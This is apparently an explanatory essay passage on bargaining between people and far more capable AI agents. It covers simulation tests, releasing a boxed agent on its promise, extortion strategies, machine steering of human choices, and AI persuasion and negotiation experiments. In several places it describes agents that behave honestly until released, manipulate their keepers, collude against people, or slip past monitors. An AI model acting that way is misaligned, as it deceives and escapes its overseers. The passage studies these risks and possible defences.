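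The company then shares part of the assistant's code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run it in isolation and see whether it would cheat. In one equilibrium of this new game, she tests the assistant five times in six and otherwise trusts it. The company earns $25,000 by being honest. If it cheats, it gets $150,000 when Alice doesn't test and nothing when she does, which also averages $25,000. It cheats 7% of the time, just often enough to make testing worth the $7,000. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company $25,000.

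If the test were cheaper, the company would cheat less often, but Alice would still test five times in six. If the test cost more than $20,000, she would do better to keep her money in the bank. Kovařík and colleagues also find games in which both players are worse off when one can simulate the other, for example when they can cooperate only if the simulated player has some privacy.

A follow-up, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), allows the simulated player to make random choices that the simulation can't foresee. Simulation can still create better outcomes for both players when they need to trust each other as well as coordinate, but the bad equilibria of the original game remain.

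Alice's test works only if the assistant can't tell that it is being tested, or can't act on that knowledge. A far more capable agent might recognise the test and behave honestly until Alice handed over the money. It might also change after the test. Testing an agent today is therefore much easier than predicting what it will do once it becomes far more powerful.

### Releasing an agent on a guess

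Some forum writers apply this problem to a person who has locked up an agent that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. The person offers to release the agent if it promises to leave half the universe for things that people value. The person doesn't understand the agent's mind well enough to tell whether it would keep this promise, and guesses that there is a 50% chance it would. Releasing it would then secure, on average, a quarter of the universe for things that people value, which may look attractive if a rival laboratory is about to release its own agent.

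The forum writers reply that the person should expect nothing. This person can't tell an honest agent from a treacherous one and would release either, and the treacherous one would then get twice as much of the universe as the honest one. Keeping the promise can benefit the agent only if the person would not have released an agent that was going to break it.

A calculation shows how sensitive the person's decision has to be to the agent's honesty. Let *q* be the probability that the person would recognise a treacherous agent and refuse to release it, and suppose the person would always release an honest one. If the agent promises a share *s* of the universe and its policy is to keep that promise, it gets 1 − *s*. If its policy is to keep everything, it gets the whole universe with probability 1 − *q* and nothing otherwise. Keeping the promise is therefore better for the agent only if *s*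 is less than *q*. If the agent promised half the universe, *q* would have to be above 50%.

The forum writers think even a much smaller request could fail. A single star system is roughly one part in 10²⁴ of what the agent could reach, so it would be worth giving up if *q* were even slightly above that. But they think a superintelligence could be certain to within one part in 10²⁴ that the person's decision did not depend on its honesty, which takes as much evidence as correctly predicting about 80 coin tosses in a row. The agent could study records of the decision, or scan the person's brain, and confirm that the person never understood the part of the agent's mind that mattered.

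The calculation also assumes that the agent follows an updateless policy. An agent that considers only what its actions will cause has no reason to pay once it is free, however well the person read it beforehand.

Even a person who could read the agent would face other problems. The agent would have to understand exactly what the person wanted done with half the universe, which is hard to specify in English. It might also get a better offer elsewhere. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) similarly argues that, in general, an AI system gives a supplier as much as the supplier's cooperation is worth only if nobody else can supply the same thing. The forum writers suspect that anyone who could verify such a promise could also build an agent that was good to people without a deal.

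### Objections to the argument

One commenter accepted the argument against a claim to half the universe but thought an agent might still spend a tiny fraction on people, such as a millionth or a trillionth. Even a trillionth would be about a trillion star systems on the forum writers' figures. The commenter thought the agent might do this for reasons that did not depend on a deal with the person who released it, but might still kill huge numbers of people in a conflict.

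Another commenter thought that small bargains could work if the person was impossible to manipulate, could keep the agent securely locked up, and could understand its mind when it tried to explain itself. The agent would have a reason to explain itself honestly, since it could get out only if it really would keep its side of the bargain. These are very strong assumptions, and the forum writers think the agent would more likely manipulate the person into releasing it for nothing.

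The same commenter also described how two agents might cut people out of a deal. Suppose the locked-up agent wants paperclips, and the next laboratory's agent wants staples. The person demands half the universe in exchange for releasing the first agent. If it refuses and stays locked up, the next laboratory will release the second one. The two agents could agree that the second will use three quarters of the universe for paperclips and one quarter for staples. The first agent gets more than the half the person offered, and the second gets a quarter instead of nothing. This requires the agents to predict each other well enough to rely on the agreement, and the person can't predict them that well.

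People might try to avoid this by coordinating so that only one group ever negotiates. If an agent refused to give up nearly everything, the group could store that agent and create another. The commenter replied that all the agents they might create could have the same policy of rejecting very poor offers, much as workers might all refuse a very low wage. The result would again depend on who was willing to hold out.

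Commenters also disagreed about whether people could cooperate with such an agent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. One recalled that some early work on decision theory seemed to imply they could. Someone replied that this work assumed players who could simulate each other faithfully, which people can't do.

### Substitutes for reading the other side

People make deals every day even though they can rarely read each other's minds, partly because they expect to meet again. *If Anyone Builds It* discusses what happens when two players face the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. For example, one player might cooperate at first and then copy the other's previous move.

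If you defect once, you get 3 instead of 2. If you then go back to cooperating, your partner defects in the next round, and you get 0 instead of 2. Defecting therefore pays only if the chance of another round is below one half. Defecting always pays in a round you know is the last.

According to the essay, a superintelligence strong enough to take what it wanted would be in its last round with people, much like the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. People sometimes keep promises even when nobody can punish them, and the essay gives the example of rulers who generously rewarded foreign supporters. It attributes this partly to instincts that evolved because a good reputation was useful in small groups. It argues that training an AI system is a different process and probably would not produce the same instincts.

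A superintelligence might still keep its word to people so that any other AI systems or civilisations elsewhere in the universe that were watching would trust it. The forum writers doubt that this trade would be worth half the universe to it. They also expect most of these parties to see nothing wrong with exploiting someone who trusts blindly. A commenter replied that nobody knows what these parties could offer, and that it might be worth far more than the forum writers assume.

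A court can make a promise reliable without anyone reading the promiser's mind. In the hitchhiker problem, suppose half the travellers who don't pay are taken to court and must pay $3,000. Keeping the money then costs $1,500 on average, so a selfish traveller is better off paying the $1,000. The driver only needs to know that the traveller faces this risk. For the same reason, the agent in Thompson's model buys its zinc as long as governments can punish theft.

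Courts have limits even when they can punish an AI system. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) asks how an outside authority can know what AI agents agreed to in contracts they negotiated themselves, so that it intervenes correctly. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that many existing ways of making commitments depend on social norms or threats of action in the physical world.

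The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that the law should allow AI systems to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Without these rights, an AI system can't count on keeping what it earns, and people and AI systems may each do best to attack first. An AI system that had these rights could profit from many small exchanges with people, and would lose those profits if it started a conflict. Both sides then have a reason to keep the peace, as long as trade is worth more to the AI system than what it could take by force.

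Another option, considered in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), is to design AI systems so that they can't defect. If other people can identify the system someone is using, they can cooperate without knowing that person's preferences. But somebody has to verify that the system can't defect, which might be possible for a simple trading program but would be very hard for an agent whose mind people don't understand.

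People could ask AI systems to monitor one another, but this works only if most of the monitors are honest. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models a population in which aligned systems give people a share of their resources, and misaligned ones keep everything unless monitors catch them. Suppose that share is 10%, and monitors take half of the resources of any misaligned system they detect. If the chance of detection is below 20%, misaligned systems lose less than aligned ones and spread. Suppose the chance is 40% when all the monitors are honest, and falls in proportion as misaligned systems replace them. Misaligned systems will then die out if they make up less than half of the population, and take over if they make up more.

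Better ways of making commitments could also harm people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that earns trust by committing to erase any private information it receives. The same ability to commit could be used for extortion. Levine warns that AI systems able to read each other might collude against the people they work for, and that people might not be able to detect it.

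### Deals with AI systems that are still weak

If people can't trust a superintelligence to keep its side of a deal, they might make the deal with an AI system before it becomes one. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical laboratory that expects a reckless competitor to release, within two months, a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the laboratory's own AI system. The laboratory and its system could both gain from a deal in which the laboratory lets the system become a superintelligence and the system then uses much of the universe for people's benefit.

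The essay argues that the laboratory still shouldn't agree. Even if the system could bind its future self, the laboratory couldn't tell whether it had done so or was lying or mistaken. The system might offer tools for checking its mind, but the laboratory couldn't know whether they worked. The essay grants that weaker systems may keep their promises, but argues that a weak system's promise probably wouldn't bind the superintelligence it becomes, just as few adults feel bound by what they promised when they were four.

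The problem is smaller if the AI system does its part first. Since 2025, some AI safety researchers have proposed honest deals with systems too weak to seize power. A developer might offer such a system money or other resources in return for revealing that its goals differ from the developer's, or for doing useful safety research. The system might accept because a newer model with different goals will probably replace it before it can seize power.

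In these deals, people are like Parfit's traveller. They receive something first and have to be trusted to do their part later, so if they intend to do it, they benefit from the AI system being able to read them. False promises make people harder to trust. In mid-2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to users who promised it $2,000, and some users made such promises without intending to pay. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to this, even though it expects a superintelligence to break its own promises.

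A more capable system could judge more accurately whether people would pay, but it would also have better alternatives to a deal. If a system has a 10% chance of seizing resources worth 100 and gets nothing if it fails, it should accept any reliable payment worth more than 10. If its chance rises to 90%, the payment has to be worth more than 90. Honest deals therefore require the smallest payments while AI systems are weak, but that may also be when the systems are least able to tell whether people will honour the deals.

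## Using a model of a person to change what the person does

If you would refuse any offer below $5, an agent that can only predict you has to offer $5. According to the sixth premise, a far more capable agent can also change your answer, perhaps so that you accept $1. Sunley's example of the nun and the trillion simulations was about this power.

### Foreseeing, choosing inputs and altering aims

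Suppose a woman is selling her car and has decided to refuse any offer below $5,000. A buyer with a very good model of her could use it in three ways.

He could foresee her answers and offer exactly $5,000. This leaves her response rule as it was.

He could also choose what she sees and hears before she answers. If the model shows that she gives in more easily when tired, he might call late in the evening and get the car for $4,200. He has searched for conditions in which her response rule produces the answer he wants. The rule itself hasn't changed, because it always covered what she would do when tired.

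Or he could change her aims. He might spend months becoming her friend, until she wants him to have the car for almost nothing. Her response rule is now different, so even on a quiet morning she would accept an offer she would once have refused.

Every conversation changes a person a little, so there is no sharp line between choosing the inputs she receives and altering her aims. A rough test is whether she returns to her old answer when the influence stops. By this test, befriending a seller alters her aims, because she doesn't regret the sale the next morning as a seller who agreed out of tiredness would.

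For her $5,000 minimum to protect her from a buyer who foresees it, she must therefore also keep to it under any conditions he can create, and he must be unable to change what she wants.

A person who would hold firm against almost any message can still be easy to sway if an agent can simulate them accurately. Suppose each message an agent could send you has one chance in a thousand of making you give in, independently of the others. If the agent tests 1,000 messages on an accurate simulation of you, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 5,000 messages, it is above 99%. The agent then sends you only a message that worked. Without a simulation, it would have to try its messages on you, and you would probably walk away after the first few.

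This calculation assumes that every message has some chance of working. If no message would change what you do, a longer search won't help the agent.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

An agent can also change someone's behaviour through rewards and punishments over many rounds, and it may not need a model of that person. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows how one player can force an unequal division in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the paper's version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

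Player X looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it. By choosing these probabilities correctly, X can enforce

S_X − P = k(S_Y − P)

where S_X and S_Y are the two players' average scores, P is the payoff for mutual defection, here 1, and k is the extortion factor. If k is 3, X gains three points above mutual defection for every point that Y gains. The table gives one set of probabilities that does this.

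| Previous round | Chance that X cooperates next | X's score above 1, minus three times Y's score above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 |
| Only X cooperated | 13/26 | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 |

This works because, if cooperation by X counts as 1 and defection as 0, the change in X's chance of cooperating after each round is 1/26 of the number in the last column. After a round in which both cooperated, for example, the chance goes from 1 to 22/26, a change of −4/26. After a round in which only Y cooperated, it goes from 0 to 7/26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because X can't cooperate more and more often forever. The last column must therefore average zero too, so X's average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as Y's does. Y's moves can change how often each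 row occurs, but not this relation.

If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average. Y then averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91 points per round, and X averages (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11, or about 3.73. If Y always defects, both players average 1 point. A player who cares only about their own score therefore does best to cooperate in every round, even though this helps X far more.

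Press and Dyson also simulated a Y that kept making small changes to its strategy that raised its score. With k set at 5, Y ended up cooperating fully in all the runs they tried, scoring 1.59 points to X's 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens. X can't raise k without limit, because Y's best score falls towards 1 as k grows, leaving Y almost no reason to cooperate.

As in Gilboa and Samet's model, X needs to know only that Y adapts. A person could therefore extort a far more capable agent if the agent did nothing but adapt. A longer memory would not help the agent. Press and Dyson prove that any strategy that uses a longer history gives the same scores against X as some strategy with a memory as short as X's.

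Y's position improves if Y understands that X chose this rule and might change it. Press and Dyson say that such a player has a theory of mind, and that the two are then playing an ultimatum game. X has proposed an unequal split, and Y can refuse it by defecting. When Y refuses, Y loses 0.91 points a round and X loses 2.73. If X is watching, X may lower k to get Y to cooperate again. But if X has fixed the rule and stopped watching, Y only loses by refusing.

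Foreseeing Y's response would help X choose the factor. If Y would refuse a factor of 3 but accept 2, an X who could predict this would start with 2, which gives X 3.5 points and Y 2.25.

### How people respond to extortion

People are often willing to refuse extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 students in Germany each play 60 rounds of Press and Dyson's game against a computer program, for 10 cents a point. The students didn't know what kind of opponent they faced. Two of the four programs were extortionate. The other two were generous, meaning they never aimed to earn more than the other player. Against all four, a person earned the most by always cooperating.

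| Program | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Strong extortion (k = 3) | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion (k = 1.5) | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs outscored every person they played, but they earned less than the generous programs. Against a person who always cooperated, the strongly extortionate program would have averaged about 37 cents a round, nearly twice what it actually earned. People cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortionate programs and in 68% of rounds against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortionate program never cooperated.

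Against the strong extortioner, a person who cooperated 10 percentage points less often earned 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. More than half the participants said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. Some people may not have worked out in 60 rounds that cooperating earned them more, but people did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar incentives.

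Extortionate programs did earn more than generous ones in the later experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where people played for longer and knew that their opponent was a computer. People eventually cooperated with both kinds of program about equally often. More than half of the extortionate programs earned more on average than they would have from mutual cooperation.

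Power over the other players also helps extortion succeed. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of a group could replace others. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 became extortioners and averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for those who didn't. The extortioners' partners received 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. Without such an advantage, people who try extortion often fail. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that extortion worked only in games where it is part of an equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down.

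People seem to resist less when resistance can't achieve much. This weakens the position of a person facing a far more capable agent, which may be indifferent to protest and may have other partners. But the agent has to be willing to lose money while people refuse. *Outlearning extortioners* studies "unbending" strategies. If a player keeps to one, an extortioner who adapts does better by becoming fairer.

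### Training one network to steer people

The extortionate programs used the same rule on everyone. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closer to what Sunley imagined. They first trained a neural network on people's recorded choices to imitate them. They then trained a second network to steer the first, rewarding it whenever the first did what the researchers wanted. The second network then played with real people.

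In one task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, one of which was the researchers' target. Before each choice, the steering network assigned rewards to the squares, but it had to place exactly 25 on each over the whole task. The 157 participants nevertheless chose the target square 70% of the time. The network placed the other square's rewards in rounds when it predicted people would choose the target, so that they would miss them. When someone tended to alternate, it put a reward on the other square just after that person had tried it and moved on.

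Much of this effect came from the model of human learning. The network trained on human data got the imitation of people to choose the target 76% of the time, compared with only 58% for a network trained on a standard learning algorithm instead of human data. The first network also tracked each participant's choices as they made them, but the experiment didn't measure how much this added.

In another task, participants had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The steering network set when the rare shapes appeared. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the shapes appeared at random. The network put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. It received no information about the individual, so the whole gain came from how people in general behave.

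The trust game is closest to bargaining. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money and could hand any part of it to the network. The researchers tripled this amount, and the network decided how much to return. For example, if a participant handed over 10 units, the network received 30. If it then returned 15, both sides made a profit.

A network trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another network to make the two sides' earnings as equal as possible, and the gap between them was smaller than with random repayment. The same method can therefore lead people towards a fair or an unfair result.

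However, random repayment is a low standard. Swindlers have long built trust before taking the money, without a detailed model of the victim. The experiment shows that a machine can discover this tactic by practising on an imitation of people, but not that it would do better than a skilled human.

Later attempts to steer people's choices have had about the same success. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched a competition to influence choices between two equally rewarding options. Some entrants used psychological rules of thumb and others used mathematical models. Technion UK (2025) reported that over 3,000 people took part and that the most effective schedule of rewards came from a computational model called CATIE. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the teams, is hard to reconcile with that report. It claims that the team's own entry, which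 relied on the simple idea that people are drawn to an option whose rewards follow a pattern, beat all the others, with 69.8% of choices going to the target. That figure is almost exactly what the trained network achieved in 2020.

Participants in these tasks had only cents to lose and no reason to suspect an opponent. A person who accepts $1 instead of $5 knows they are losing $4, so they have more reason to resist than the participants did.

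### AI systems that persuade

AI systems now persuade people more effectively than human experts do in written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale. Each person then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

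The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but these debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at the debaters' speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits also reduced the number of factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how far people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Speed and the amount of information therefore explain most of the lead, without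 assuming that the AI had special insight into each person.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested persuasion with real money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the model to explain what a donation would achieve. They did not run a slowed-down version of this experiment, so we don't know whether speed was again the reason. They also did not test whether information about each donor would have helped.

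Most of the effects faded, though that would not help someone who had already signed a contract. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and by then neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on what they gave.

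Persuading people to support a policy or a charity is also easier in one respect than winning a negotiation. The participants weren't dividing money with the AI and had little reason to think it would profit if they agreed. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested, and persuasion may work differently when the stakes are higher than £1.

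### AI systems that negotiate

AI systems have shown less of an advantage in bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and programs that calculated their moves from probabilities, in a trading game with real incentives. The calculating programs bargained hard and often rejected offers. People made concessions for fairness, while the language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a research review, notes that groups of people and groups of language models reached similar total gains, although people asked for more and were refused more often. These differences came from bargaining style, and the comparison did not test a model of the individual opponent.

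Some language models have bargained badly. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human buyers and sellers settled at about $230,000, halfway between their limits. GPT-4.1-mini tended towards the seller's minimum of $225,000 whichever side it played, and several models revealed the seller's limit early, against their instructions. These were small models even in 2025, so we can infer little about more recent ones from their mistakes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) sets up 2,160 negotiations with nine models and varies the model's ability, its maker and its instructions separately. This design can show whether ability or instructions matter more, but it doesn't test how much it helps to model a particular person.

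Simple tricks can also work on many opponents at once. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which language models that pretended to be desperate improved their payoffs by 20%.

An AI system may earn less from bargaining because of how people expect it to behave. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), people played five games. When they knew that ChatGPT was making the other side's decisions, they offered less and cooperated less because they expected it to be selfish, and both sides earned less as a result.

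To isolate the effect of knowing about a particular opponent, researchers could give the same AI system accurate information about its opponent in some negotiations and information about someone else in others. They would have to keep the length and speed of its messages the same, and the opponent would have to lose real money by giving in. None of these experiments used this design.

### Whether a superintelligence would manipulate its way past any bargain

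Some people expect that a superintelligence would not need to bargain, because it could find words that would make anyone agree to anything. The experiments all involve systems far weaker than that.

*Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* gives a philosophical reply. A model of you describes what you would decide in many possible situations. An agent that manipulates you heavily enough overwrites the person this model described, and what happens next is no longer your decision. The paper compares this to being caught in a supernova, which also determines what you do next without deciding anything on your behalf.

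Commenters thought this made little practical difference. One wrote that a cook can control whether a kettle boils without controlling each movement of the water. Similarly, an agent can control what you do if it can predict how you respond to each input, work backwards from the response it wants, and supply the right input. Another imagined a superintelligence that wants to help you find a spouse and might arrange a minor car accident with someone suitable when you are both ready to meet somebody. You would still be yourself and make your own decisions, and the superintelligence would get the outcome it wanted.

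The author's reply is most convincing when the agent changes what a person wants. If an agent rebuilds your mind until you want to give it everything, it has used something closer to force than to bargaining, much as if it had killed you and forged your signature. But the reply doesn't protect your property, because the agent ends up with it either way. The reply is also less convincing when the agent only chooses your inputs, because that leaves your mind intact, as a buyer does by phoning when the seller is tired.

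One commenter mentioned someone who repeats whatever a cult leader tells them. Such a person can still change their mind and leave, even if their former self seems to be gone. An agent that wanted lasting cooperation would have to keep influencing the person or change them more deeply.

Changing a person more deeply can also make the agent's model of them less useful. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that their imitation network learned from people in ordinary conditions, while the steering network may push people into conditions that the data don't cover. The imitation network's predictions are likely to be poor there. An agent that relied on past behaviour would have the same problem, though one that could simulate a brain in full would not.

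The manipulation claim is also weak because prediction and search can find the most effective message but can't guarantee that it will be effective enough. For example, no sentence will make you hold your breath for an hour. The commenter with the kettle accepted this limit, writing that control extends only as far as the inputs can reach. Another commenter expected that some level of intervention, well short of altering the brain, would work on essentially everyone.

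Present evidence doesn't establish how much an agent could change what a person does by choosing what that person perceives. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that small changes to a picture, designed to fool a machine, also influence how people classify it, but far less than they influence machines. Researchers designed those changes using models of machine vision, and someone with an accurate model of a human brain might find stronger ones. In the steering experiments, the share of people's choices that went to the intended option rose from 50% to about 70%, which is far from complete control. But these results come from crude models and brief contact, so they are a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do.

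An agent can also lose deals if people know it is able to manipulate them. If a fair deal would earn you $5 and a manipulated one would cost you $20, you are better off not talking to the agent when the chance of manipulation is above 20%. The agent then gains nothing from you either. Refusing to talk protects you only if the agent has no other way to reach you.

### Delay, advisers, delegation and fixed rules

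People who can't trust themselves to resist manipulation can limit what reaches them or hand the decision to someone else. A waiting period gives persuasion time to fade. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues supports this over months, but they didn't measure how much fades after a day or a week. Waiting does little good if the agent can keep talking in the meantime. Limiting the length and speed of its messages would remove the advantage that the AI systems had over debaters, but it wouldn't stop an agent that had found one very effective sentence.

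An adviser who has to approve the deal gives the agent a second person to convince. If a message has a 10% chance of persuading you and, independently, a 10% chance of persuading your adviser, it has only a 1% chance of persuading you both. But if the message exploits a weakness that everyone shares, the adviser adds almost no protection. The adviser is most useful if they see only the terms of the deal and never talk to the agent.

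You could also let a representative negotiate for you. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* studied a game in which several groups had to contribute enough money to reach a shared target. People tended to elect representatives who held back their own group's money and pressed the other groups to make up the difference. A representative like this may be harder to pressure than the people they represent, while a language model that accepts most offers would be a poor choice. But if every group elects a representative who holds back money, the groups may miss the target.

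Fixed rules go further, because they leave nobody to persuade. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* describes a system in which an ordinary program calculates every price by a set formula and a language model only writes the messages. A haulier can flatter or deceive the language model without changing the price. But anyone who learns the formula can offer exactly the least it accepts, so the owner should set that minimum at a price they would be content to receive every time.

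A fixed rule can also shut out information that the owner needs. If a buyer truthfully reports that a house has a cracked foundation, a seller whose program ignores all messages may turn down the best offer the house will ever get. The program could instead respond only to facts that an independent surveyor has confirmed. The other side can then influence it with real evidence, but not with eloquence or good timing.

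*Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (2025) presents an attack on people who make a series of decisions with an AI system's help. The attack's success depends on its timing. If people check the system's advice only at predictable moments, an attacker can wait until they aren't checking. Random checks remove this opportunity, much as choosing by coin toss protects a player in matching pennies.

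People may also be able to detect that someone is steering them. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes a way to audit systems that hand out rewards, using very small networks whose workings researchers can inspect. Such an audit could catch the kind of steering Dezfouli and colleagues demonstrated, but a far more capable agent might use methods the auditors had never seen.

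These defences must be in place before the agent begins to influence the person, and the person must not be able to cancel them during the negotiation. If a seller can switch off the pricing program at any time, the buyer can still try to persuade the seller to do so.
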